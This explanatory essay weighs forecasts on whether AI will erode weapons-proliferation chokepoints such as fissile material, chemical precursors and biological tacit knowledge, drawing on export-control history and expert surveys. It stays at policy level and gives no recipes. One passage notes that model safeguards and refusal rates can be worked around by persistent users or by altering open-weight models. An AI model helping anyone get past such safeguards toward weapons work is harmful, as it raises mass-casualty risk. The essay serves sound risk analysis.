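# Will AI speed the spread of weapons technology past its chokepoints? The forecasts and their evidence

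## What chokepoints are, how they weaken, and where AI could act

Weapons proliferation is the spread of weapons, above all nuclear, chemical and biological ones, to states or groups that did not have them. Treaties prohibit most of it. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and two other conventions ban biological and chemical weapons for all their members. Governments also try to keep proliferators, the states or groups that seek a weapon they do not have, from obtaining what they would need to build one.

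A chokepoint is a material, machine or skill that a weapons programme needs and that few suppliers or people can provide. Much of what goes into a weapon is sold commercially, in quantities too large for any customs service to police, so governments concentrate on the few items that a programme cannot easily buy elsewhere or do without.

The clearest example for nuclear weapons is fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A plant must enrich mined uranium, usually with gas centrifuges, to raise the share of the isotope that a weapon uses. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution*, identify acquiring and processing fissile material as the fundamental challenge of a nuclear programme. Their study, which the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored, drew on a year of interviews, a survey and a workshop with weapons specialists.

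One chokepoint for chemical weapons is the supply of precursors, the industrial chemicals used to make the toxic agent. Members of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of exporting countries, require export licences for 89 precursors, according to the group's *Activities*. Biological weapons depend less on bulk supplies, because living organisms multiply, and more on skill. The same countries license exports of specific pathogens and some dual-use equipment (equipment with both civilian and military uses), but Bajema and Zarka attribute much of the difficulty to growing and stabilising organisms and keeping them effective until use. Few people have that skill, and there is little data from which to learn it because it has almost no civilian application.

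### What supply-side controls achieve

States try to deny proliferators what they need through supply-side controls: export licensing, supplier agreements and interdiction (stopping suspect shipments in transit). The main nuclear supplier agreement is the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Seven states formed it after India's nuclear explosion of 1974, as Blackford recounted in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (2005), and its guidelines are voluntary. For equipment specially designed to produce fissile material, members require the buyer to accept international inspection of all its nuclear activities. The group began to control dual-use goods after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered in the early 1990s, and each government judges for itself whether the risk of misuse is acceptable for these goods. Members tell one another when they refuse a sale,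 so that the buyer cannot simply try the next country.

*Key Elements of an Effective Export Control System*, a guide for governments and companies from Export Control Resources, says export controls are meant to create "obstacles and bottlenecks" in secret programmes without blocking every relevant export. A programme that cannot buy a controlled machine has to build it, make do with something worse or go through middlemen, all of which take time and money. Middlemen also leave traces, and the guide lists exposing illicit purchases and gathering intelligence among the functions of export controls, along with delaying programmes and making them more expensive.

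Blackford treats proliferators' efforts to get around the controls as evidence that the controls have had some effect. The traditional suppliers had not exported a complete plant for enriching uranium, or for separating plutonium from spent fuel, since the 1970s. If they had been willing to sell such plants, Iran and Libya might never have needed A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who took centrifuge plans from the European enrichment company Urenco and later ran a black market in the technology.

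Delay helps only if inspectors, diplomats or intelligence agencies use it. Iran and Libya nearly acquired production-scale enrichment plants from Khan's network before other governments found out and responded, and Blackford concluded that export controls might not always delay a programme long enough for inspections to work. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, takes a far more favourable view of the same episode. Khan's customers were buying the same parts for the same demanding machine, so Western intelligence agencies could track the parts once they knew what they were. This made it possible to intercept a shipment to Libya in 2003, and Montgomery concludes that the trade, on balance, slowed proliferation. That reading fits Libya, which gave up its programme, better than North Korea, which learned to make centrifuges at home and, as Montgomery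 concedes, used them to enlarge its stockpile. On both readings, the controls gave other governments time and visibility but did not reliably end a determined programme.

Export controls also need suppliers to keep taking part, and many developing states dispute the controls' legitimacy. These states cite Article IV of the NPT, which recognizes every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. China, although a member of the NSG, has taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly in resolutions that passed with growing support in 2021, 2022 and 2024, as Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann report in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (2025).

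### Access lag and decay

The access lag is the time between a technology becoming mature among its first users and a proliferator being able to make it work. Obtaining a blueprint or parts is not enough to end the lag. Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages: diffusion, when new users gain access to it; adoption, when they put it into production or wide use; integration, when they alter their existing systems to incorporate it; and stabilization, when other states act to contain or reverse the spread. A proliferator can stall at any stage, so no technology has a single access lag. An industrial state may need a few years to copy a machine that a poorer state still cannot run after twenty.

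A chokepoint decays when the access lag shortens or the cost of getting past it falls. The best-documented case is the centrifuge. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) used the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret US and British government studies to argue that nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. According to a news report on the study, Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that access to technology had stopped being a real constraint by the 1970s and 1980s, and that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources. The chokepoint weakened because the technology needed for a nuclear weapon stayed the same while ordinary states became more capable.

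Chokepoints weaken for several ordinary reasons that don't require AI. One is the commercial spread of equipment, which is plainest in biotechnology. Bajema and Zarka describe an industry of start-ups, academic laboratories and service providers whose tools overlap heavily with those a weapons programme would want, whereas the nuclear sector is less commercial, more tightly regulated and slower to change. Case Lackner and Zarka observe in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain* (2025) that supply chains for all kinds of manufactured goods have become more international and convoluted. A longer chain makes the final user of a part harder to identify.

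Journals, textbooks and digital design files record what an earlier generation had to discover, and universities and industries train people to use it. A country with both the published knowledge and the trained people needs less from abroad, so even growth unrelated to weapons weakens a chokepoint.

Chokepoints can also weaken when buyers of weapons technology become suppliers themselves. Ellis's *Beyond Nonproliferation* (2001) named Russia, China and North Korea as the most significant of these secondary suppliers. It found that the traditional nonproliferation tools might slow a programme, raise its cost or stigmatise it, but left these suppliers' trade largely unaffected. Khan sought centrifuge technology for Pakistan before selling it to others. Blackford also concluded from Khan's network that manufacturers in countries outside the supplier agreements could make some of the most advanced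 nuclear equipment once someone gave them the designs and know-how.

All of this would continue without AI, so a shrinking access lag is not by itself evidence that AI has had an effect. As an invented example, suppose a state would have needed 20 years to master a technology in 1990, and today would need 12 years without AI or 10 with it. The lag has shrunk by ten years, and AI accounts for two of them. A forecaster would be wrong to attribute all ten years to AI, or to treat the other eight as proof that AI is irrelevant.

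Governments can also lengthen the lag again. Germany tightened its export laws in 1990 and 1992 after its companies were found to have supplied Iraq's weapons programmes. According to Export Control Resources, its weak system became one of the world's strongest within a few years. Montgomery expects governments to react similarly if a new technology seriously lowers the barriers.

The access lag measures what a proliferator could do after deciding to try, so a short lag does not mean that many states will build weapons. The number of states able to build nuclear weapons has grown much faster than the number that have them, and Montgomery takes this gap as a reason to doubt that the next technology will set off a rush. Kemp holds the opposite view of how hard the technology is but reaches a related conclusion, that if the technical barrier has mostly gone, policy should turn to the motives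 of states. AI may have little effect on whether a state decides to try.

### Which knowledge, and in whose hands

Forecasts about AI and weapons often conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different kinds of knowledge, users or organisations.

Written knowledge is anything that can be put in a document, such as a formula, a drawing or a set of instructions. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people learn by practice and example. Montgomery gives the example of riding a bicycle, and notes that Khan's stolen plans were incomplete and inaccurate and didn't include the designers' reasons for choosing one material or dimension over another. AI systems train largely on written and other recorded material, so they are clearly useful for written knowledge, but how far they can also supply or replace tacit knowledge is disputed.

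Uplift is how much AI improves what a person or group can do, compared with other sources such as a search engine, a library or a colleague. A chatbot that correctly answers a question about laboratory work therefore provides no uplift to someone who would have found the answer in a textbook that afternoon.

Novice uplift is the gain to people without relevant training, and expert uplift is the gain to people who already have it. Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for novices and call the gain for skilled or well-resourced users "raising the ceiling". Either can be large while the other is small. A beginner may learn a great deal from a clear explanation that an expert would find trivial, yet still be unable to do the work it describes. A program that searches through design variants may save weeks for an expert who needs no explanation and would notice when the program's output was wrong.

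States and small groups differ in more than skill. A state can collect specialised or classified data, hire separate teams for computing and engineering, and build AI models for its own purposes. A small group will mostly depend on public models and off-the-shelf tools, and it has to stay hidden without a state's territory and institutions to protect it. The specialists whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed expected capable states to gain the most, whereas much of the public worry is about individuals or small groups using chatbots to develop biological weapons. A forecast that AI will save an established state programme a year of design work is therefore compatible with a forecast that it will barely help a terrorist cell.

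The type of weapon matters as much as the user. Bajema and Zarka divide a weapons programme into research and development, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery, and point out that a proliferator has to master all five. Faster research does little for a nuclear programme that is waiting for fissile material. It could do more in biology, where research tools are already sold commercially, but a proliferator would still have to master the later stages.

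### Three routes for AI

AI could shorten the access lag through engineering design, fault-finding and robotic laboratories.

AI engineering tools can simulate components and compare many designs before anyone builds one. A team with few experienced designers might then reach a workable design sooner, provided it can also manufacture the resulting components.

Troubleshooting comes afterwards, when the team has to work out why a part failed or an experiment gave the wrong result. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the safety report lists help with troubleshooting experiments among the abilities of general-purpose AI, but describes the effect on real-world risk as highly uncertain because of the practical barriers to making such weapons.

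In a robotic laboratory, machines carry out experiments that are sometimes chosen by AI and sometimes ordered remotely by customers. Such a laboratory could do some of the manual work that a weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit or train people to do, though people still have to equip, supply and maintain it.

The question is whether AI makes the access lag shorter than it would have become anyway, and if so, by how much, for whom and for which weapon.

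## The case that AI will shorten the path

One argument for a large effect is that AI could ease a shortage of specialists. A proliferator can buy or copy equipment, but it also needs people who know how to use it, and a country may have very few of them. If AI can do part of their work cheaply, the access lag should shrink faster than it would through ordinary technical progress.

### Machine expertise in place of scarce specialists

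In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, may soon stand in for the skilled people a state has needed to design a nuclear bomb and conceal the work. They call this "knowledge substitution". An LLM trained on scientific papers and technical manuals could guide less experienced staff through tasks that once required a veteran. Allison and Herzog expect LLMs to help with producing fissile material in a similar way. Combined with 3D printing, LLMs might also let a state make parts that it would otherwise have to import, which would weaken export controls.

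They base their expectation on the pace of AI progress. In 2023 LLMs did about as well as undergraduates on some standardized tests, and by 2025 they showed competence in specialized scientific and engineering skills. In the worst case, Allison and Herzog write, the most advanced systems "may rival entire weapon design teams within just a few years". They concede that this expertise is often narrow and that models can be less reliable than human researchers. They also consider several ten-year scenarios. In the mildest, AI levels off at about the ability of a good graduate student.

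They also claim that some states may have stayed away from nuclear weapons partly because the task looked too hard, and might reconsider if it came to look feasible. If that is right, AI would lead more states to try, as well as help them succeed faster.

All this assumes that a lack of specialists is what holds a programme back, and that a state without them can make good use of AI's advice. Montgomery doubts the second assumption because weak institutions often fail to put new technology to use. He cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete the centrifuge based on Khan's stolen plans, whereas countries that developed their own simpler machines took two years on average. Pakistan had followed the plans into attempting a machine too difficult for its industry. AI could mislead a weak programme in the same way, although a model, unlike a stolen drawing, can also answer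 questions about the reasons for a design.

Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery's cases concern hardware, whereas general-purpose AI is a commercial product in use almost everywhere, so most states will already have people skilled with it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations. But those hobbyists already had the skill the military wanted, which was flying drones. Someone who uses AI every day at a bank or a software company has learned how to prompt it, but still can't tell whether its answers about nuclear engineering are correct.

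Bajema and Zarka's specialists, looking five to ten years ahead, expected capable states to benefit most, though these states least need a substitute for experts. Knowledge substitution would change the number of nuclear-armed states most if it worked for less capable states.

### Weapons skill as a by-product of commercial AI

A proliferator might not have to pay to develop this expertise, because commercial customers already do. Allison and Herzog point out that specialized software follows market demand, so a tool that no industry wants will probably never exist. But LLMs are general, so the lack of a market for weapons software offers little protection. Developers push them to master mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning because broader ability brings in more revenue, and a model sold for office work or drug discovery gains some weapons-relevant competence as a result.

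Choussat makes the same argument in *AI and Cheap Weapons*, the first part of a series mostly about terrorists and other non-state groups. Medical researchers might want a model that can analyze how diseases spread, and a chemical company might want one that finds cheaper industrial compounds. Neither is interested in weapons, but a weapons maker could use the skills they would be paying for.

According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), OpenAI has warned that its models' ability to reason about biological data could help "people with minimal expertise" create biological threats. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested models for hazardous biological and chemical knowledge, and most exceeded its warning thresholds, which used experts' own scores as one reference point for biology. Those were general models, so the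 result fits the by-product argument well. It shows that the models have dangerous knowledge, but not that they can run a development project, and the evaluators did not test whether they could carry out biological research on their own.

The argument holds only if AI's general ability carries over to weapons work, including the parts with no civilian counterpart. That is plausible for basic physics or molecular biology, where weapons programmes and universities use the same knowledge. It is less plausible for keeping a biological agent effective until use, which has almost no civilian application, so commercial progress in AI could leave the later stages of a programme nearly as hard as before.

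The most direct objection is that developers can withhold a model's skills from users. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all tightened their safeguards, and *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* notes Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. But a refusal rate on test questions is a weak guide to what a persistent user could obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safeguards as improved but still imperfect. Safeguards also matter less for open-weight models, which users can alter.

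### Can tacit knowledge be put into words?

Both arguments so far face the objection that weapons work requires tacit knowledge, which a model could hardly pass on in a chat window even if it had it. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this barrier is much weaker than biosecurity specialists assume. They focus on motivated individuals and biological weapons, and think the danger already exists.

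Brent and McKelvey begin with the definition of tacit knowledge. As *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises the point, knowledge is no longer tacit once someone puts it into words. They then break the supposed barrier into separate abilities, which they call "elements of success", such as acquiring materials or carrying out a procedure, and ask whether an AI model could explain each one.

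Two kinds of evidence support these forecasts. One is the case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out a bombing in 2011. He had no real scientific training but used material from the internet to learn difficult chemistry and build the bomb. His notes record repeated problems that he had to solve himself, so he was doing more than following a recipe. Brent and McKelvey devote a chapter to him and assert that his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

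The other kind of evidence comes from scientists' efforts to document virus work in full. If a careful author can record the steps and the small decisions between them, then much of what is called tacit knowledge is just knowledge that nobody had written down. To test whether AI could convey this knowledge, Brent and McKelvey held long dialogues with three 2024 models, made by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task.

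Brent and McKelvey also criticize the safety assessments that led developers and outside evaluators to conclude that the models of the time added little risk. They say the assessments wrongly assumed that a user would need hands-on skills no model could supply, and relied on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that miss how AI can help both untrained and skilled people. They want tests built around the elements of success, but warned in the June 2025 version of the paper that the window for such tests to make a difference "may have already closed". Experts who took part in discussions for the Federation of American Scientists (2026) similarly complained that testing of the most advanced models lags behind what the models can do. But they still listed the role of tacit knowledge in laboratory work among the things that make the risk hard to measure.

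The Breivik case is good evidence that a determined amateur can learn more than experts expect. But he succeeded more than a decade before today's chatbots, with the help of the internet, so his case can't show any uplift from AI. Brent and McKelvey's argument also requires that AI would enlarge the group of people who could do something similar. One success can't establish that, because it doesn't show how many others tried and gave up, or which of them would have succeeded with better advice. The dialogues with the models are more relevant, but they test the advice and not whether a beginner could act on it. Trials with people in real laboratories test that more directly.

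In the sharpest reply, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that analysts make tacit knowledge look easy to transfer by defining it as a set of laboratory tips. Some of this knowledge is unconscious, so even the person who has it could not write it down. Some is spread across a team, so no single member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation's working habits also affect whether an experiment succeeds.

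Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but these were not enough for the factory to make the weapon. Scientists from the institute had to come and work beside the factory's staff, and adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of experiments. The whole effort took five years and produced a weapon that differed from the original. The Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site. A beginner with an AI adviser would face a further problem, because someone without basic training cannot recognise a serious error in the instructions.

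The Soviet cases are strong evidence that having a protocol doesn't mean being able to carry it out. But they concern factories producing weapons for a state, and a small group with more modest aims might not need everything that Stepnogorsk needed. The visiting scientists could also answer questions about a protocol, and AI now does some of what they did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that general-purpose AI can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and can help with troubleshooting over live video and audio. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which models were better than 94% of the tested experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, using knowledge that virologists consider rare. This evidence supports Brent and McKelvey on knowledge that one expert could explain to another, but it doesn't cover knowledge that exists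 only in an experienced team.

Allison and Herzog cite Brent and McKelvey when they argue that AI could lower the tacit-knowledge barriers to nuclear weapons. This extrapolates a long way from the RAND evidence, which concerns bench work that one person can do with modest equipment. A nuclear programme is a large industrial organisation, much more like Stepnogorsk.

### Cheaper AI and cheaper weapons

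Even a very capable model would do little for poor states or small groups if only a few rich companies could afford it. Choussat's series argues that this limit will not last. It begins with what makes each weapon expensive. For biological weapons, the main cost is expertise, which AI can increasingly supply. For nuclear weapons, even free expertise would leave the "irreducible physical costs" of enrichment and large-scale manufacturing, as Choussat calls them. This is an important concession, because Choussat expects AI to have very large effects, and it makes Choussat's position somewhat different from Allison and Herzog's.

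The historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. The cult had plenty of money, but its biological weapons failed and its sarin was less deadly than it might have been. Choussat blames a poor understanding of the weapons and thinks expert advice would have made them far more lethal. Bad technical judgement clearly hurt the cult, but it doesn't follow that its members would have recognised good advice or been able to follow it.

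The second part of the series, *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, is about the price of AI itself. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls because hardware improves and developers find more efficient methods. Choussat estimates that a dollar buys about three times as much effective computing each year. If that rate held for five years, a training run that costs $1 billion now would then cost about $4 million.

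Choussat applies this trend to a model that could give expert advice across the sciences. A leading company could afford to train one by the early 2030s, and by the end of that decade the cost would fall to a few million dollars. Choussat starts from an estimate of the computing needed for a model whose scientific papers nobody could tell from a human scientist's. He treats that estimate as a rough upper limit, so useful help with weapons could come much earlier. If Brent and McKelvey are right, it came in 2024. The dates are therefore better read as a late estimate of when the strongest kind of help becomes cheap.

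A group may not have to train its own model. A trained model is a file, and once someone has stolen or published it, nobody can recall the copies. Running a model of a given ability also takes less computing power than it used to. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined benchmark results for more than 5,000 LLMs and found that the model size needed for a competitive score had fallen more than tenfold in a year. Those scores measure general ability, so they are only indirect evidence of how fast models that run on small machines are gaining weapons-relevant skill.

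Heim and Pilz argue in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that falling costs let more groups reproduce existing abilities, but also help the largest investors, who can use the savings to build something better. Choussat agrees, and expects the leading companies to discover dangerous abilities first, which would give governments some time to act before these become cheap. But even a permanent lead protects others only if someone uses it to build better defences or tighten control. A proliferator needs only a model good enough for the weapon it wants, not the best in the world, just as a 1960s centrifuge is still good enough to enrich uranium.

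The larger gap in the argument is that cheap advice doesn't necessarily make weapons cheap. Pimpale (2026) tries to fill this gap for military hardware in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published by *AI Frontiers*. The article predicts that "one engineer could do the work of many" by handing most tasks to AI agents, programs that carry out work with little supervision. The engineer would do only what agents can't yet do, such as running experiments. Pimpale thinks this could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

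Pimpale's evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. Most of that is desk work. The remaining 31% to 51% went on producing what they sold, which mixes desk work with physical labour and purchased parts. If AI made all the research, administration and sales free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level, well short of a tenfold cut. The rest of that cut would have to come from production and parts. Pimpale argues that parts are expensive largely because of the engineering and testing behind them, and gives the example of a satellite sensor that can sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. That may be true of specialised equipment made in small numbers,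 but much of the cost of fissile material is in the plant itself, so the same shouldn't be assumed there.

Pimpale's article is also about existing nuclear powers rather than new proliferators. Pimpale asks whether one with a large AI lead could afford the weapons and sensors to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says that only the United States and China could plausibly attempt this. There, Pimpale judged the AI of early 2026 to be poor at reasoning about physical objects, attributed this to a lack of training data, and expected developers to fix this weakness. Pimpale also accepts that even unlimited intelligence would not speed up a project further once engineers were waiting for experimental results.

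The two cost arguments imply that different actors would benefit. Choussat fears that powerful AI will become cheap enough for almost anyone, while Pimpale's scenario depends on one country staying far ahead. Both could happen, but Pimpale's tenfold figure is for a superpower with its own AI industry and an existing arsenal, so it doesn't automatically apply to a poor state starting its first centrifuge plant.

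### A smaller claim about chemical weapons

In *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Jogalekar (2025) is more cautious, judging that AI and other computational tools can make the malicious production and use of nerve agents by individuals "marginally but consequentially more probable". Jogalekar sets no date, but describes the change as already under way and expects the obstacles to fall further as models improve.

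The word "consequentially" depends on the assumption that a few more successes would do great harm. Jogalekar accepts that AI may not make home laboratories and mass-casualty attacks widespread. But he argues that even a small rise in successful attempts could seriously disrupt a country, and might give an unstable or autocratic government a pretext to suspend civil liberties.

Nobody knows what the probability was to begin with. Jogalekar says there is no publicly documented case of an amateur trying to make a nerve agent, so a marginal increase could mean one more attempt in a decade or in a century. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that some experts hold a similarly modest view, also without a number. They argue that general-purpose AI makes developing chemical or biological weapons somewhat easier than internet access alone does.

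## The case that AI will change little for most proliferators

Jogalekar expects a marginal change, and many weapons specialists hold a similar view. They accept that AI helps with reading, calculation and design, but think most proliferators fail because they lack materials, can't organise the work, don't have the hands-on skills for it, or never make a serious attempt. If they are right, AI could become very good at science and still shorten the access lag only slightly.

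### Forty years of warnings about biotechnology

According to *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, analysts since the 1980s have warned that one innovation after another would put biological weapons within reach of untrained people. They have said this about synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological parts), made-to-order DNA, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls this the "de-skilling" narrative, because each new tool supposedly removed the need for skill.

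In her account, the historical programmes instead struggled mainly with building and keeping tacit knowledge, fitting the stages of the work together, and adapting procedures to a new site, as at Stepnogorsk. A protocol may not allow for something as small as a difference in the water. Contamination can also occur at every stage between a pathogen and a finished weapon, and even the American and Soviet programmes sometimes could not overcome it.

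Covert programmes are in a worse position because most start with little relevant expertise, and the way they organise to avoid detection makes it harder for their staff to learn. Export controls can also leave them buying from whoever will sell. They may then end up with equipment that doesn't fit together and have to do more research to make it work.

This record is a good reason to distrust any forecast based only on the first stage of a weapons programme. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to disappoint in the same way, because the earlier inventions were laboratory tools that couldn't answer questions about why an experiment had failed. The rarity of biological attacks also doesn't prove that the earlier warnings were wrong about skill, since few people may have wanted to carry one out.

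Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't claim that AI is harmless, but she wants governments to study what scientists can and cannot do with it in real experiments before regulating it. She warns against starting from worst cases, citing biosecurity projects launched after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that proved costly and ineffective.

Specialists also disagree about how much skill a biological attack requires. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by working beside someone experienced and failing repeatedly. An instruction to handle a liquid "gently" means different things for different molecules, and a novice who damages a sample may never find out why. Olvera's main example is again Aum Shinrikyo, whose team included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody.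 Choussat blamed a poor understanding of the weapons, whereas Olvera blames the team's inexperience with the particular steps. The case can't settle the disagreement, because the cult seems to have made both kinds of mistake.

Writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They and their co-authors draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The two sides may have different weapons in mind. A state programme has to produce and deliver an agent reliably, while a lone attacker might settle for much less.

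If Jia and colleagues are right, AI could matter a good deal to someone with no training, since basic skills are presumably the easiest to teach. But a very large number of trained biologists would then already have the skills to do harm, and almost none have used them that way, so lack of skill could not be the main reason attacks are rare.

### Why weak programmes struggle with new technology

Montgomery makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons, and expects emerging technologies to have a small net effect. Mistakes with complex technology are easy to make and hard to diagnose. A state also needs what he calls absorption capacity, which includes money, the ability to focus and experiment, and a mature organisation. The states that seek foreign help are often the least able to use it. Suppliers transferred sensitive nuclear technology at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, with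 limited success. Non-military regimes that revolve around one leader seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments and to succeed less often, because they run their programmes badly.

Montgomery's example of a recent false alarm is 3D printing. A 2015 article on a *Washington Post* blog said that people could already print guns at home and that nuclear weapons would be next. In practice, printers were slow, had trouble with large parts and still required manual work before and after printing. Engineers also knew less about the properties of printed parts than of machined ones. Montgomery finds no evidence that 3D printing has increased the risk of proliferation. He thinks it is more likely to help advanced nuclear states improve their arsenals than to help states without nuclear weapons acquire them.

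His "net effect" is what remains after other governments have tightened their controls and improved their monitoring. AI could therefore help a proliferator considerably and still leave the overall balance about where it was. His conclusion is less relevant to the access lag than it first appears, because the lag concerns what the proliferator can do. Montgomery mentions that AI could speed up the prototyping of centrifuge parts, but he says little else about it as an aid to weapons work. Most of his discussion of AI concerns analysts who use it to look for secret programmes. His argument is based on centrifuges and printers, so applying it to a model that can explain a design fault is an extrapolation.

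Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI comes with a workforce already used to it, which answers part of the argument. A state doesn't have to build a chatbot or train its engineers from scratch to use one, so in Montgomery's terms diffusion would be quick and adoption fairly easy. Integration would still be slow, because managers would have to change how the programme designs, tests and makes things. In a badly run programme, managers can ignore good advice from AI just as they can ignore it from their staff. A custom-built model would be harder still. Bajema and Zarka point out that people who can develop advanced AI rarely work in the same teams or institutions as nuclear engineers, chemists or biologists.

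Some researchers make a similar argument about AI's effect on society as a whole. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" technologies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect how fast AI transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in the models. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

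The comparison with weapons holds only in part. A secret programme needs no approval from a drug regulator or ethics board, but it does have to wait for physical tests, and its managers may resist change as much as any hospital's. The position of Kapoor and colleagues also better supports the view that AI's effect will be slow than the view that it will be small. They criticise people who identify a bottleneck without asking whether anyone can widen it, which a determined proliferator would ask too. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on keeping AI away from dangerous users.

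### What weapons specialists expect

The most systematic evidence for the sceptical view comes from a study by Bajema and Zarka, dated September 2025, which the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation released in January 2026. They used a literature review and preliminary interviews to write a survey of about 150 questions, some answered with ratings and others in writing. Experts from government, universities and industry then discussed the findings at a workshop and built scenarios. For most of the core questions, 20 to 42 people answered on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons.

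Because there are few historical cases of AI in weapons programmes, Bajema and Zarka relied on the opinions of specialists who advise or support governments. Respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it adds most to what skilled and well-resourced proliferators can already do and does less to help others catch up. They expected the greatest near-term effects in planning, operational support and disinformation. Help in these areas could make an attack worse, but it does little to help anyone obtain the weapon.

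For nuclear weapons, Bajema and Zarka sum up the effect as "efficiency, not accessibility". Most respondents thought AI could help with simulation and design if it had good data, and that it might also help somewhat with running and troubleshooting enrichment. They expected less from generative AI. AI can't produce fissile material, and Bajema and Zarka conclude that it doesn't significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a programme.

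Their verdict on biological weapons is "new efficiencies, old hurdles". AI could help most in early research, by searching the literature and proposing designs. Respondents also thought automation would greatly help to scale up production, especially in well-resourced programmes. But living organisms behave unpredictably, and experiments still require skill. Most of the experts interviewed thought AI might let sophisticated proliferators go further without fundamentally changing the risk from less skilled groups.

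For chemical weapons, the conclusion is "incremental gains, not a revolution". There was strong agreement that AI can predict toxicity and help design new agents, given enough data. But many traditional agents already work, so a proliferator has little reason to invent a new one. Bajema and Zarka say AI may lower the barrier marginally for newcomers, and Jogalekar says almost the same.

The point about traditional agents is part of a broader argument that old methods are often good enough. Weapons scientists solved many of the technical problems decades ago, and the remaining obstacles may be a scarce material, a specialised plant or a shortage of people. A sensible proliferator would ask what AI adds before spending money on it. A custom model needs data that is often classified or doesn't exist, and specialists to prepare the data and check the results. Bajema and Zarka conclude that many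 proliferators may prefer traditional methods and may not turn to AI at all in the near term.

This argument is convincing as a reason not to expect a wave of new weapon designs, but less convincing about whether AI will help states build old ones. A state that has never built a centrifuge might want help understanding a machine from the 1960s and finding out why its own copy doesn't work, even if it has no need for AI to invent a better one. A commercial model may be enough for that.

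### How much weight the survey can bear

The survey collected opinions and didn't test what anyone could do with AI. Respondents answered the sections that matched their expertise and interests, and could skip questions, so the group answering differed from one weapon to another. When only 17 people answer a question, each answer accounts for about six percentage points. Bajema and Zarka mostly report the results with phrases such as "most respondents" and "a majority" rather than percentages, which makes it hard to tell a narrow majority from near-unanimity.

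Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. They may know more about how their own governments' programmes worked than about how a poorer state would improvise. Weapons specialists may also misjudge AI. Bajema and Zarka themselves warn that nuclear experts, who are used to a field that changes slowly, can become dangerously complacent about AI, which changes so fast. All the answers predate the 2026 models.

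The study is also less clear about who gains from AI than its slogan suggests. The main text puts states with strong technical expertise first. But the appendix suggests that AI could matter more to countries newly pursuing nuclear weapons than to established nuclear powers, whose designs are already optimised. For biological and chemical weapons, it says AI most helps "mid-level actors", such as scientists who know their field but not how to turn an agent into a weapon.

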